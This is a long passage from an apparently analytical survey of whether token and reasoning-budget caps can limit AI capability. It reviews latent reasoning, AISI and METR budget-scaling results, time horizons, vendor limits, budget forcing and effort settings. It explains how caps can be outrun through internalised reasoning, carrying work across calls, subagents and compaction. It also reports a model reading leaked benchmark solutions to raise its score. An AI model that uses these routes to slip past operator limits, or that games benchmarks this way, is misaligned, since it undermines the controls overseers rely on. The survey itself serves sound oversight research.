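A cap on written reasoning limits a model less if the model can learn to do that reasoning in its layers instead of writing it out. Deng and colleagues tried to train models to do this in 2023 and 2024. In the later version, they fine-tuned a model on worked solutions and deleted more and more of the steps as training went on. The trained model solved over 50% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with no visible reasoning.

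He and colleagues correctly point out that such a model still answers in one pass and has the same ceiling. But this doesn't reassure an operator much when nobody knows the ceiling, and grade-school problems are probably far below it.

Internalizing has been hard to extend. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B to use filler. The model developed strong preferences for certain kinds, such as color names, and improved at the tasks, but filler gave it no lasting advantage over answering directly. Fine-tuning on examples also failed. An earlier paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), found that models that had learned two invented facts through fine-tuning couldn't combine them without a chain of thought, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The network contained both facts and had well over the depth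 needed for two lookups, so the limit came from how the model had learned the facts.

Another approach keeps the chain of thought but fits it into fewer tokens. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in special tokens that have no meaning in ordinary language. These tokens still count toward a token cap, but a cap based on models that reason in English would be too high for models trained this way.

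### Longer problems and longer chains

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) left the models' reasoning in place, unlike the experiments above, and made the problems longer. They tested five small models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The tasks were adding $n$ numbers, checking whether $n$ brackets match, finding the parity of $n$ bits, and reporting the item at a given position in a list of $n$. Each model got 100 problems at every size, up to $n = 500$.

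An exponential curve fitted the success rates well:

$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the success rate on the smallest problems, $p_\infty$ is the rate it falls to on very large ones, and $\nu$ sets how fast it falls. For addition, $\nu$ rose from about 26 numbers in the smallest model to about 364 in the largest. Doubling a model's parameters multiplied $\nu$ by about 1.6.

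*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) explains that a constant risk of error would produce such a curve. If a model handles each number correctly 99.5% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it gets 61% of 100-number sums right and 8% of 500-number sums. The decline provides little evidence about seriality, because it appeared on all four tasks, including looking up an item by its position, which needs no serial work.

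Output length grew much more slowly. Among correct answers it followed a power law, and on the lookup task doubling the list made the output less than 1.5 times as long. Larger models didn't write systematically shorter answers than smaller ones. At that rate, a cap ten times as high would allow lists about 65 times as long if the cap were the only constraint. But success was already falling exponentially with up to 75,000 tokens available. Some failures were chains that never finished, which Laber and colleagues counted as wrong, so a higher cap might have made a few of them correct.

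Laber and colleagues don't claim that the pattern holds beyond these models, and the original R1 behaves differently. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested R1 on a problem about which items belong together, at sizes up to 144, and its error rate peaked at about 3.4%. Someone who set a cap based on the smaller models that imitate R1 would badly underestimate R1 itself.

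A long chain of thought can also be a sign that the model is failing. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted R1's MATH-500 answers into ten groups by length. Accuracy peaked at 93% among fairly short answers and fell to 44% among the longest. A cap that cut off only the longest group would mostly stop attempts that would have failed anyway, but it would also lose the 44% that succeeded. In models such as Qwen3, accuracy hardly varied with length, so the same cap would mostly stop correct answers.

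Reasoning can even make a model worse. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained some models to write a proof before judging a logical statement true or false, and others to judge it directly. They tested both on statements with longer proofs than any in training. Writing proofs helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. On a family of statements with very long proofs, the direct models were up to 50 points more accurate, partly because the proof-writing models often never stopped writing. This accuracy was measured only on a yes-or-no question, which a model can sometimes get right by a shortcut.

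Frontier agents work under different conditions from these models. An agent can use a program to do long arithmetic, and it can run tests and correct its mistakes, whereas the exponential curve is based on the assumption that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. An agent would also still have its files and tool results if its chain of thought were erased.

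## Tests of frontier models at rising token budgets

An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Evaluators usually give it a task and a limit on tokens, time, money or turns (passes through the loop), and they count the task as failed if the agent reaches the limit. Until late 2025 the exact limit seldom mattered. Agents lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so with a larger budget they mostly ran longer before failing.

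The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reran some of their private cyber tests with much larger budgets for *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, 2026). AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or something like it, so a run could continue past the limit of the context window. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as unsolved.

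Averaged over tasks, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens might solve 30% at 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, the model would need about 400 billion tokens to solve every task. Further gains quickly become expensive, but at the 50-million-token limit AISI paid only about $10 per run on average and always less than $60.

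Individual tasks do not follow the straight line. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, shows that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. Success therefore goes from rare to common within a narrow range of budgets, and each doubling of the budget takes the model past that range on a few more tasks. A cap just below a task's range can make success very unlikely for that model in a single run.

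### One protocol for seven benchmarks

AISI's March result covered only cyber tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues applied the same approach to a wider range of tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five general benchmarks, and added earlier AISI results from ten models on 71 short cyber tasks and from five models on The Last Ones, a long cyber exercise with 32 milestones. The combined results cover 12 different models released between April 2025 and April 2026, all of which have since been replaced by newer models.

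Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens on the general benchmarks, 50 million on the short cyber tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. In the general tests, the software compacted the text once it passed 130,000 tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. A second model ended the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. Every model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the software told it after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other, only that the answer had been saved.

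These tests also capped each call at 16,000 reasoning tokens. Scores on some benchmarks still rose over millions of tokens, because the software carried the work from one call to the next.

The totals overstate the length of reasoning, however, because they include input, and an agent normally resends its whole context with every call. If the context averages 100,000 tokens, a budget of 10 million covers about 100 calls, with at most 1.6 million reasoning tokens in total. The repeated input probably also explains how AISI could run 50 million tokens for $10, since developers charge much less for input the model has already processed.

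McFadyen and colleagues report a curve for each model instead of a single score. With $N$ runs, the average score at a budget of $t$ tokens is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where $s_i$ is the best score in run $i$, $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes a similar view in a review of capability metrics: one score at one budget is enough if the curve reliably flattens early.

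The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual budget for each benchmark and the largest budget tested. Where published tests use a range of budgets, the comparison starts from the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
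| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied between models by 10 or 11 points either way. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, so each problem accounts for about 8 points.

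By contrast, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. The two results are compatible, because McFadyen and colleagues started measuring at 7.3 and 16 million tokens, when the models had already made most of their gains. An operator who capped the total budget at 1 million tokens would therefore considerably reduce these models' ability at software work, while a cap of 16 million would barely reduce it.

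### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve of score against token budget as nearly flat if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the short cyber tasks at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the curves for the two oldest models flattened early, while the later models mostly kept improving. On The Last Ones, the curve for the oldest model flattened at a low score, and the curve for the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, flattened at a high score.

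On HealthBench, every model's score leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and do little when feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues also say that the models may lack the medical knowledge, or that the automatic grader may not reward better answers.

Even here, the model is capable of more than the flat curve suggests. When any above-median answer counted as a success, splitting the budget among ten independent runs and keeping the best answer raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. A user would benefit from this only if they could recognize the best answer, and many users can't do that on medical questions.

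The ability to recognize a right answer also matters on the other benchmarks, because the curves count any correct submission, even one the model later replaced with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it was not.

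In most conditions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, more than nine in ten unsuccessful runs ended before reaching the token limit because the model kept giving the same answer. On TerminalBench with feedback, by contrast, 39% of failed runs used up the whole budget, even at 10 million tokens.

Ten short runs were a poor substitute for one long run on tasks that need tools. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs did better only when the total budget reached at least 23 million tokens, while on Humanity's Last Exam they were already better at about 219,000. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs even at the largest budget. This fits the narrow ranges that Jorgensen and colleagues describe, because if a task needs 3 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million will usually all fail. So a cap on each run can limit an agent more than the usual calculation for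 repeated attempts suggests, provided that unfinished work can't be carried into the next run.

### What newer models gain

A new model can do better on a benchmark by solving tasks that no earlier model solved, solving the same tasks more often, or solving them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured all three, counting a task as solved only if a model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more reliable on every one except HealthBench. They used significantly fewer tokens on four of the six, with the largest reductions on the cyber tasks and HealthBench.

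These results suggest that newer models get around a token cap mainly by doing things their predecessors couldn't do at any budget tested, and less often by using fewer tokens. But AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Testing an old model without a cap therefore doesn't show what a new model will do under a cap. Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which new tasks a model would become able to solve. They could, however, distinguish successive generations using as few as 20 runs of 1 million tokens each. A full evaluation uses far more tokens, with five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens.

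### Tokens and human time

AISI's July summary compares the number of tokens a task needs with the time it takes a skilled person. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens by any model. Longer tasks needed more tokens even in these runs, so wasteful agents don't fully explain the pattern. Fixed budgets therefore cut off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

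AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of "roughly 0.7–1.0". It adds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. These examples don't match the most natural reading of the exponent. From a minute to an hour, human time increases 60-fold and tokens increase about 1,000-fold, so tokens grow as the 1.7 power of time. From an hour to a 40-hour week, the power is about 1.9.

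The exponent may instead describe how human time grows with tokens. The table starts from 3 million tokens for an hour's work and shows what each reading implies for the other examples.

| Human time | AISI's example | Tokens grow as time$^{0.7}$ | Tokens proportional to time | Time grows as tokens$^{0.7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | Thousands | 170,000 | 50,000 | 9,000 |
| One hour | Millions | 3 million | 3 million | 3 million |
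| 40 hours | Billions | 40 million | 120 million | 580 million |

Only the last column comes close to AISI's examples, so it probably reflects what the exponent means. The Last Ones is some evidence against this interpretation. At 3 million tokens an hour, it should take 60 million tokens under proportional scaling and more than 200 million by the last column, but the actual minimum was about 30 million.

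*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* also suggests that token use grows more slowly than human solving time. On a set of mathematical programming puzzles, the tokens GPT-5.4 used per correct answer grew as the 0.644 power of human solving time. The fit leaves out puzzles the model usually failed, and including them would raise the tokens per correct answer on hard puzzles. Scatter in the data also complicates the comparison, because it lowers the fitted exponent whichever variable is on the vertical axis. If the fit used ordinary least squares, swapping the axes would give an exponent of 0.84 rather than 1.55, the inverse of 0.644, so an exponent below 1 in one direction doesn't imply an exponent above 1 in the other.

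The effect of a token cap depends on which reading is correct. If an operator cuts the token limit to a tenth, the longest task the model can complete shrinks by a factor of about 27 if tokens grow as the 0.7 power of time, but only by a factor of 5 if time grows as the 0.7 power of tokens.

The time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how many tokens a model will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use with expert ratings of difficulty on 500 software problems and found a modest correlation. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. A token cap meant to block tasks that take people a long time would therefore also stop some short tasks and miss some long ones.

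The largest token budget was for MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI that asks a model to rebuild an existing program from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models could not. A billion tokens is 400 times the 2.5 million per task that AISI had been using in its standard cyber tests.

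### How long a cap lasts

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI uses a rate of 80% for its cyber tasks. The best models it tested had a horizon of about 14 hours with a budget of 50 million tokens and about 2 hours with 2.5 million, so cutting the budget twentyfold shortened the horizon about sevenfold.

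AISI also estimates that horizons at 2.5 million tokens have doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. As an illustration, suppose an operator holds every user to that budget and the trend continues. The sevenfold reduction is then worth

$$\log_2 7 \times 4.7 \approx 13 \text{ months}.$$

Counting from July 2026, a model under the cap could by August 2027 do what the best model in AISI's tests did with twenty times as many tokens.

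If horizons under the cap doubled every 3.6 months instead of every 4.7, the cap would last about 10 months, until May 2027.

A cap can stop protecting against a given task even as the gap between capped and uncapped models grows. For models released in the year before its July summary, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the capped horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, the uncapped one would double about every 2.9. After 13 months, the capped horizon would be 14 hours and the uncapped one about 300, more than twenty times as long. The cap would become more useful each year to an operator who wants to stay behind the frontier, but it would no longer help one who wants to rule out a particular 14-hour task.

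The operator could instead keep lowering the cap. To hold the horizon at 2 hours for those 13 months, the operator would have to cut the budget by roughly the same factor of twenty, to 125,000 tokens, assuming tokens and horizons kept the same relationship at smaller budgets. Even the tighter published tests on TerminalBench allow over 900,000 tokens, so by then the cap would block a lot of ordinary computer work.

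The horizons are less certain than these calculations suggest. AISI derived the results at 2.5 million tokens from longer runs, counting any success after that point as a failure. METR points out that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and an agent told its token budget may also use tokens more efficiently. The horizon under a 2.5-million-token cap could therefore be longer than 2 hours, in which case the cap would stop being an effective limit sooner. METR also quotes a post in which AISI says that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate horizons. This suggests that the 14-hour figure relies heavily on the fitted curve.

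METR estimates time horizons for software tasks in a similar way. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that uncertainty about human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), who also reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for models, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. If AISI's cyber tasks behave in the same way, the step from 2 to 14 hours reflects a real increase in difficulty.

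### Larger tasks or more effort

A model may use ten times as many tokens because its task is ten times as large, or because it uses more tokens on the same task. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, reserves the term "inference scaling" for the second case. He measures the cost of the model's work as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. He expects this fraction to stay about constant up to some task length, as it does for human workers, and to rise steeply beyond it. A better model moves that point to longer tasks. Greenblatt drew his graphs from invented data to illustrate the idea, so they aren't evidence that models behave this way.

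AISI's figures allow a rough test. When the budget grows 20-fold, from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, the horizon grows 7-fold, so the tokens available per hour of human work nearly triple. By Greenblatt's measure, most of the extra budget goes to larger tasks and a smaller part to more effort per task.

Cost would not have stopped anyone from running a model at this level. A run at the 50-million-token limit cost AISI less than $60 in March, while 14 hours of a person's time costs $1,400 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. METR's review describes a measure called the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a human with the same budget. METR thinks that on most current tasks, agents do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones.

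The philosopher Toby Ord replied that METR's published curves start out much steeper than Greenblatt's sketches, with some models' horizons growing as the fifth power of compute or faster. Greenblatt answered that METR had made those curves by cutting agents off early, so they don't show the best a model could do at a low budget, and Ord accepted this. The objection also applies to AISI's horizons at 2.5 million tokens.

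An operator needs a different cap in each case. If large jobs need more tokens, a total budget limits the size of the job a user can finish, until models can do the same job with fewer tokens. If the model is instead spending tokens on extra attempts and checks, a budget mainly reduces reliability, and the user may still succeed with some luck.

### Plateaus and the value of training

Some researchers see firmer limits to what extra tokens can do. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared published benchmark scores with the number of tokens each model used. In every release period, scores leveled off beyond some number of tokens. Models trained with more computation scored higher at every token budget. The paper was a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt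 to superintelligence development. It doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view.

This conflicts with AISI's results less than it seems. Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best models in each range of token use, so different points on a curve can come from different models, whereas AISI tested the same model at increasing budgets. Several of the benchmarks consist of exam questions, which offer less opportunity for long work with tools than AISI's cyber tasks do. Scores also generally peaked at higher token counts over time, which matches AISI's finding that newer models make better use of large budgets.

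The project also estimated how far inference can replace training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, one group of models needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while a group trained with ten times as much computation needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both factors are within the range given earlier by Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated that 10 to 100 times as much inference could make up for a tenfold reduction in training.

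If the same exchange rate held generally, a tenfold increase in training compute would make up for a cap that cut tokens by a factor of 14 to 25. But the rate varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific coding benchmark. On tau2-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more per token.

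Curves can also flatten within a single run. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and recorded every solution they submitted. Individual runs varied widely, but the averages followed an S-shaped curve plotted against the logarithm of time. The middle of such a curve is nearly straight, so the steady gains per doubling that AISI found could be part of a curve that levels off at larger budgets.

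Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests why some models level off early and others don't. If a developer trains a model on tasks that use at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning each, the model may improve up to 100,000 tokens in use and no further, because it never learned to use more. Tillman thinks this describes early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. He uses the term "compute extrapolation" for a model's ability to keep improving well past the amounts used in training, and he believes that AI companies began to master this only within the last year, perhaps only in some domains. That would fit the change AISI noticed in November 2025, though better software around the models could also have contributed.

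To measure it, Tillman defines $N$ as the compute per task below which 99% of the training compute was spent. The ceiling of extrapolation is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope compares actual performance with the trend below $N$. If $f(C)$ is the performance that this trend predicts at compute $C$, the slope at that point is the number $p$ for which

$$\text{performance at } C = f(N) + p\,[f(C) - f(N)].$$

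With $p = 1$ the model improves just as it did within its training range, and with $p = 0$ more compute doesn't improve it. Tillman expects some models to have a ceiling thousands of times higher than $N$, or no ceiling.

AI companies don't publish how much compute they use per task in training, so outsiders can't calculate $N$. Outsiders also can't tell from a flat curve whether a model has reached the limit of its ability or just wasn't trained on longer tasks. In the second case, the developer could move the plateau by training the next version on longer tasks, without making the model larger.

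## Limits in deployed products, and how capped calls add up

Companies that sell access to models set limits mainly to control spending and demand, whereas evaluators set a token budget to find out what a model can do. The companies also leave many settings to the customer, the person or business whose software calls the model.

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four current Claude models, from the small Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2. All four have a context window of 1 million tokens and can write up to 128,000 tokens per request. OpenAI gives nearly the same limits for GPT-6 Astra. Its window is 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill 922,000, and its maximum output is 128,000.

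DeepSeek's V4 models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters. On the company's own service they also have a context window of 1 million tokens, but DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists a maximum output of 384,000 tokens, three times Claude's. DeepSeek has since released V4.1 Flash, which Brand and Lambert (2026) covered in October in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*.

Within the maximums, Anthropic's customers can choose or request further limits:

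| Limit on Claude | How firm it is | Who can change it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Hard | Anthropic | None given |
| Output tokens per request | Hard | Customer, up to Anthropic's maximum | Cost |
| Effort | Soft | Customer | Cost and speed |
| Task budget, in tokens | Advisory | Customer | Cost, speed and an orderly finish |
| Session budget, in dollars | Hard, except for requests already running | Customer | Cost |
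| Tokens per minute and monthly spending | Hard | Anthropic, though customers can set lower limits or ask for higher ones | Misuse, capacity and overspending |

Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels, from low to max, and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort the model still reasons about hard problems, but less than at higher levels. Customers can't turn reasoning off on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, and OpenAI rejects requests to turn it off on GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

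The limit on output tokens is firm and covers the reasoning and the answer together. But an agent that uses tools makes many requests while working on one instruction, and each request has its own limit. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* therefore warns customers that the limit doesn't cap the cost of the whole job.

Two other settings apply to a whole job. A task budget shows the model a running countdown of the tokens it has left, so that it can pace itself and finish in time. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes this budget as a hint, which the model may exceed. The platform enforces a session budget by adding up the cost of everything the agent does and starting no new requests once the total reaches the limit. The customer can raise or remove that limit at any time, according to Anthropic's *Session budgets*. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, illustrates the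 need for a session budget with an unattended agent that retries an unreliable test until morning.

Preventing misuse is a stated reason only for the per-minute and monthly usage limits. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says they exist to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity", and new customers may start with lower limits partly to prevent fraud and abuse. The standard monthly caps are $500, $1,000 and $200,000, depending on the customer's tier, and the largest customers negotiate terms with no monthly cap. At $20 per million output tokens, $500 buys 25 million tokens from Opus 5.5. The lowest standard tier allows 400,000 output tokens a minute, so a customer could use up the month's allowance in about an hour. At the prices AISI paid in March, $500 would cover at least eight cyber runs of 50 million tokens each. These caps may well slow large-scale abuse, but they are far too high to keep a customer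 below the capability levels AISI measured.

### Cutting the chain short

The simplest way to impose a limit is to stop the model when it reaches a set number of tokens. OpenAI warns that this can happen before the model has written any of its answer, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. It recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when a customer first tries its reasoning models.

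With budget forcing, a model that reaches its reasoning budget still gives an answer, because the software ends the reasoning and makes the model answer from what it has written so far. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *s1*, using a 32-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. The method can also lengthen a chain of thought by adding the word "Wait" when the model tries to stop. This raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30.

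NVIDIA built this kind of control into its open Nemotron models. In *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the user sets a limit on reasoning tokens. Once the model reaches it, the software waits for the next line break and inserts the marker that ends the reasoning. If no line break comes within 500 tokens, it inserts the marker anyway.

At first the model often made up for the lost reasoning by writing a longer answer, and in other cases it kept reasoning after the marker. The longer answers disappeared after the developers added examples with truncated reasoning to the training data. How well a cap on reasoning alone works therefore depends on how the developer trained the model, whereas a cap on all output also limits any reasoning in the answer.

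A cap sometimes made Nemotron models more accurate. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) reports gains on several tasks with caps between 2,000 and 12,000 tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports gains with a cap of about 13,000:

| Benchmark | Accuracy without a reasoning cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, math with images | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| MMLongBench-Doc, long documents | 54.5% | 56.8% |
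| VideoMME, questions about videos | 67.5% | 70.3% |

NVIDIA says the cap helps by stopping the model from repeating itself in a loop or reasoning too long about easy questions. The test setup probably contributed too. Both conditions allowed 16,384 tokens in total, so a model without a cap could use them all on reasoning and never answer, while the cap always left about 2,000 tokens for the answer. These gains don't show that a cap would help a model that had plenty of tokens for both.

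An unfinished chain of thought can also contain more information than a forced answer reveals. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compared four ways to get an answer from reasoning that stopped after 500 to 16,000 tokens. An answerer called Jev was the most accurate on average at every budget. It did significantly better than forcing an answer in 21 of 35 model-benchmark pairs and significantly worse in none. An operator who tests a cap only with forced answers could underestimate how useful the capped reasoning is to someone who reads it.

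### Training a model to several effort levels

Effort settings work differently, because developers have to train the model to respond to each level. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) summarizes how they do this. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to respond to a keyword in the instructions. The developers of Kimi K3 penalized attempts that exceeded a token budget for the problem. The developers of Inkling, another open-weight model, gave the model an effort value during reinforcement learning and penalized it for each token. "High" can therefore mean quite different things in different models, and nothing in these methods ensures that a higher level does at least as well as a lower one on every task.

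Sun and colleagues tested eight models at up to five effort levels each on competition mathematics, science questions, 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. At higher effort, models usually solved more tasks overall but failed some they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before. All eight models solved some Terminal-Bench tasks at their lowest setting and failed them at their highest.

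The models attempted each agent task only once per setting, so chance alone would make them fail many tasks at the higher effort setting that they had solved at the lower one. A model with an 80% chance of solving each of the 89 tasks at either setting would do this on 14 tasks on average. In a further analysis with four runs per setting, Sun and colleagues still found such losses, at rates they describe as comparable to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that more reasoning harms performance on particular tasks, though it does show that a lower effort setting doesn't cleanly separate possible tasks from impossible ones.

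Some of the benefit of higher effort came from reading existing solutions rather than reasoning. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the history of each software project could contain the finished solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort, and its success rate rose from 61% to 77%. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59% of tasks at both settings. Other models, including Kimi K3, still improved with effort, although 44 tasks are too few to measure such differences precisely.

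Smaller comparisons are just as uneven. In *CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning from images, going from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. In *LOLPlay* (2026), where models play the game League of Legends in real time, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at both low and medium effort, and 6 at high effort. Slow reasoning may be a handicap in such a game, but the experiment didn't isolate that cause.

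### Less reasoning per call, more calls

Sun and colleagues' results also show that a limit on reasoning affects a single answer and an agent differently. In the mathematics test, the model had one call and no tools, while on Terminal-Bench it could make any number of calls until time ran out.

| Model | Math, reasoning off | Math, low | Math, highest tested | Terminal-Bench, reasoning off | Terminal-Bench, low | Terminal-Bench, highest tested |
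|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 76% | 97% | 39% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7% | 90% | 97% | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 97% | 100% | 66% | 76% | 82% |
| Inkling | 26% | 78% | 94% | 43% | 31% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65% | 96% | 95% | 65% | 56% | 70% |

With reasoning off, Terra scored 90 points lower in mathematics and 13 points lower on Terminal-Bench than at its highest setting. Inkling got its best Terminal-Bench score with reasoning off. The tasks differ in kind, so the number of calls can't be the only reason for the contrast between mathematics and Terminal-Bench. A model with reasoning off can also still work through a problem in its visible answer, which may be why Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher in mathematics with reasoning off (80%) than at low effort (72%).

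On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna made an average of 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off. Turning reasoning off saved reasoning tokens but made the total cost 4.6 times as high as at low effort, because the model reread its growing history with every call.

### Ten calls of 1,000 tokens

Suppose an operator caps each call at 1,000 tokens, and a problem needs a 10,000-token chain of thought. If the software passes the full text from each call to the next, the model can complete the chain in ten calls, with ten times as many serial steps as one call allows. If the software passes on notes instead, the model has to use some of its tokens to write them. With 200 tokens of notes at the end of each of the first nine calls, 8,200 tokens remain for reasoning.

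In general, $k$ calls with a cap of $c$ tokens allow

$$\text{total output} = k \times c,$$

and the cap fixes only $c$. In AISI's main tests, $c$ was 16,000 reasoning tokens, but a budget of up to 30 million tokens per attempt left room for hundreds of calls.

These products carry work from one call to the next as a standard feature, because agents can't function without it. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 models use their reasoning from earlier turns by default. Anthropic tells customers to send the model's reasoning back unchanged while the model is using tools.

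A total budget avoids the problem, but the operator has to decide what to count. If every call receives all the earlier working, then over the ten calls in the example the model rereads 0 + 1,000 + ... + 9,000 = 45,000 tokens and writes 10,000. A budget of 50,000 tokens would stop the job early if rereading counts, but otherwise the job would use only 10,000 of them. Anthropic's task budgets count each piece of text once, however often the software sends it, whereas AISI's totals include the repeated input.

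Subagents multiply the token allowance by running in parallel. If a model hands parts of a job to four subagents, each of which can write 128,000 tokens in a call, they can produce 512,000 tokens between them. This adds total computation without lengthening any one chain, unless the subagents pass their results on to further calls. Raschka expected GPT-5.6's Ultra mode to score about the same as the ordinary maximum setting, because the four subagents mainly make the work faster. OpenAI's "pro" mode also does extra model work to produce a single answer, and the customer pays for all of it.

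Anthropic's session budget covers this case because all the subagents in a session share it. Spending can still exceed the budget, since each subagent may finish the request it has started. A single Fable 5.2 request that produced the full 128,000 tokens would cost $5.12 for the output alone, so a session with several subagents and a 50-cent budget could, in the worst case, overspend by many times that budget. But in Anthropic's example, a session with a 50-cent budget stops at 53 cents.

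### Repeated attempts

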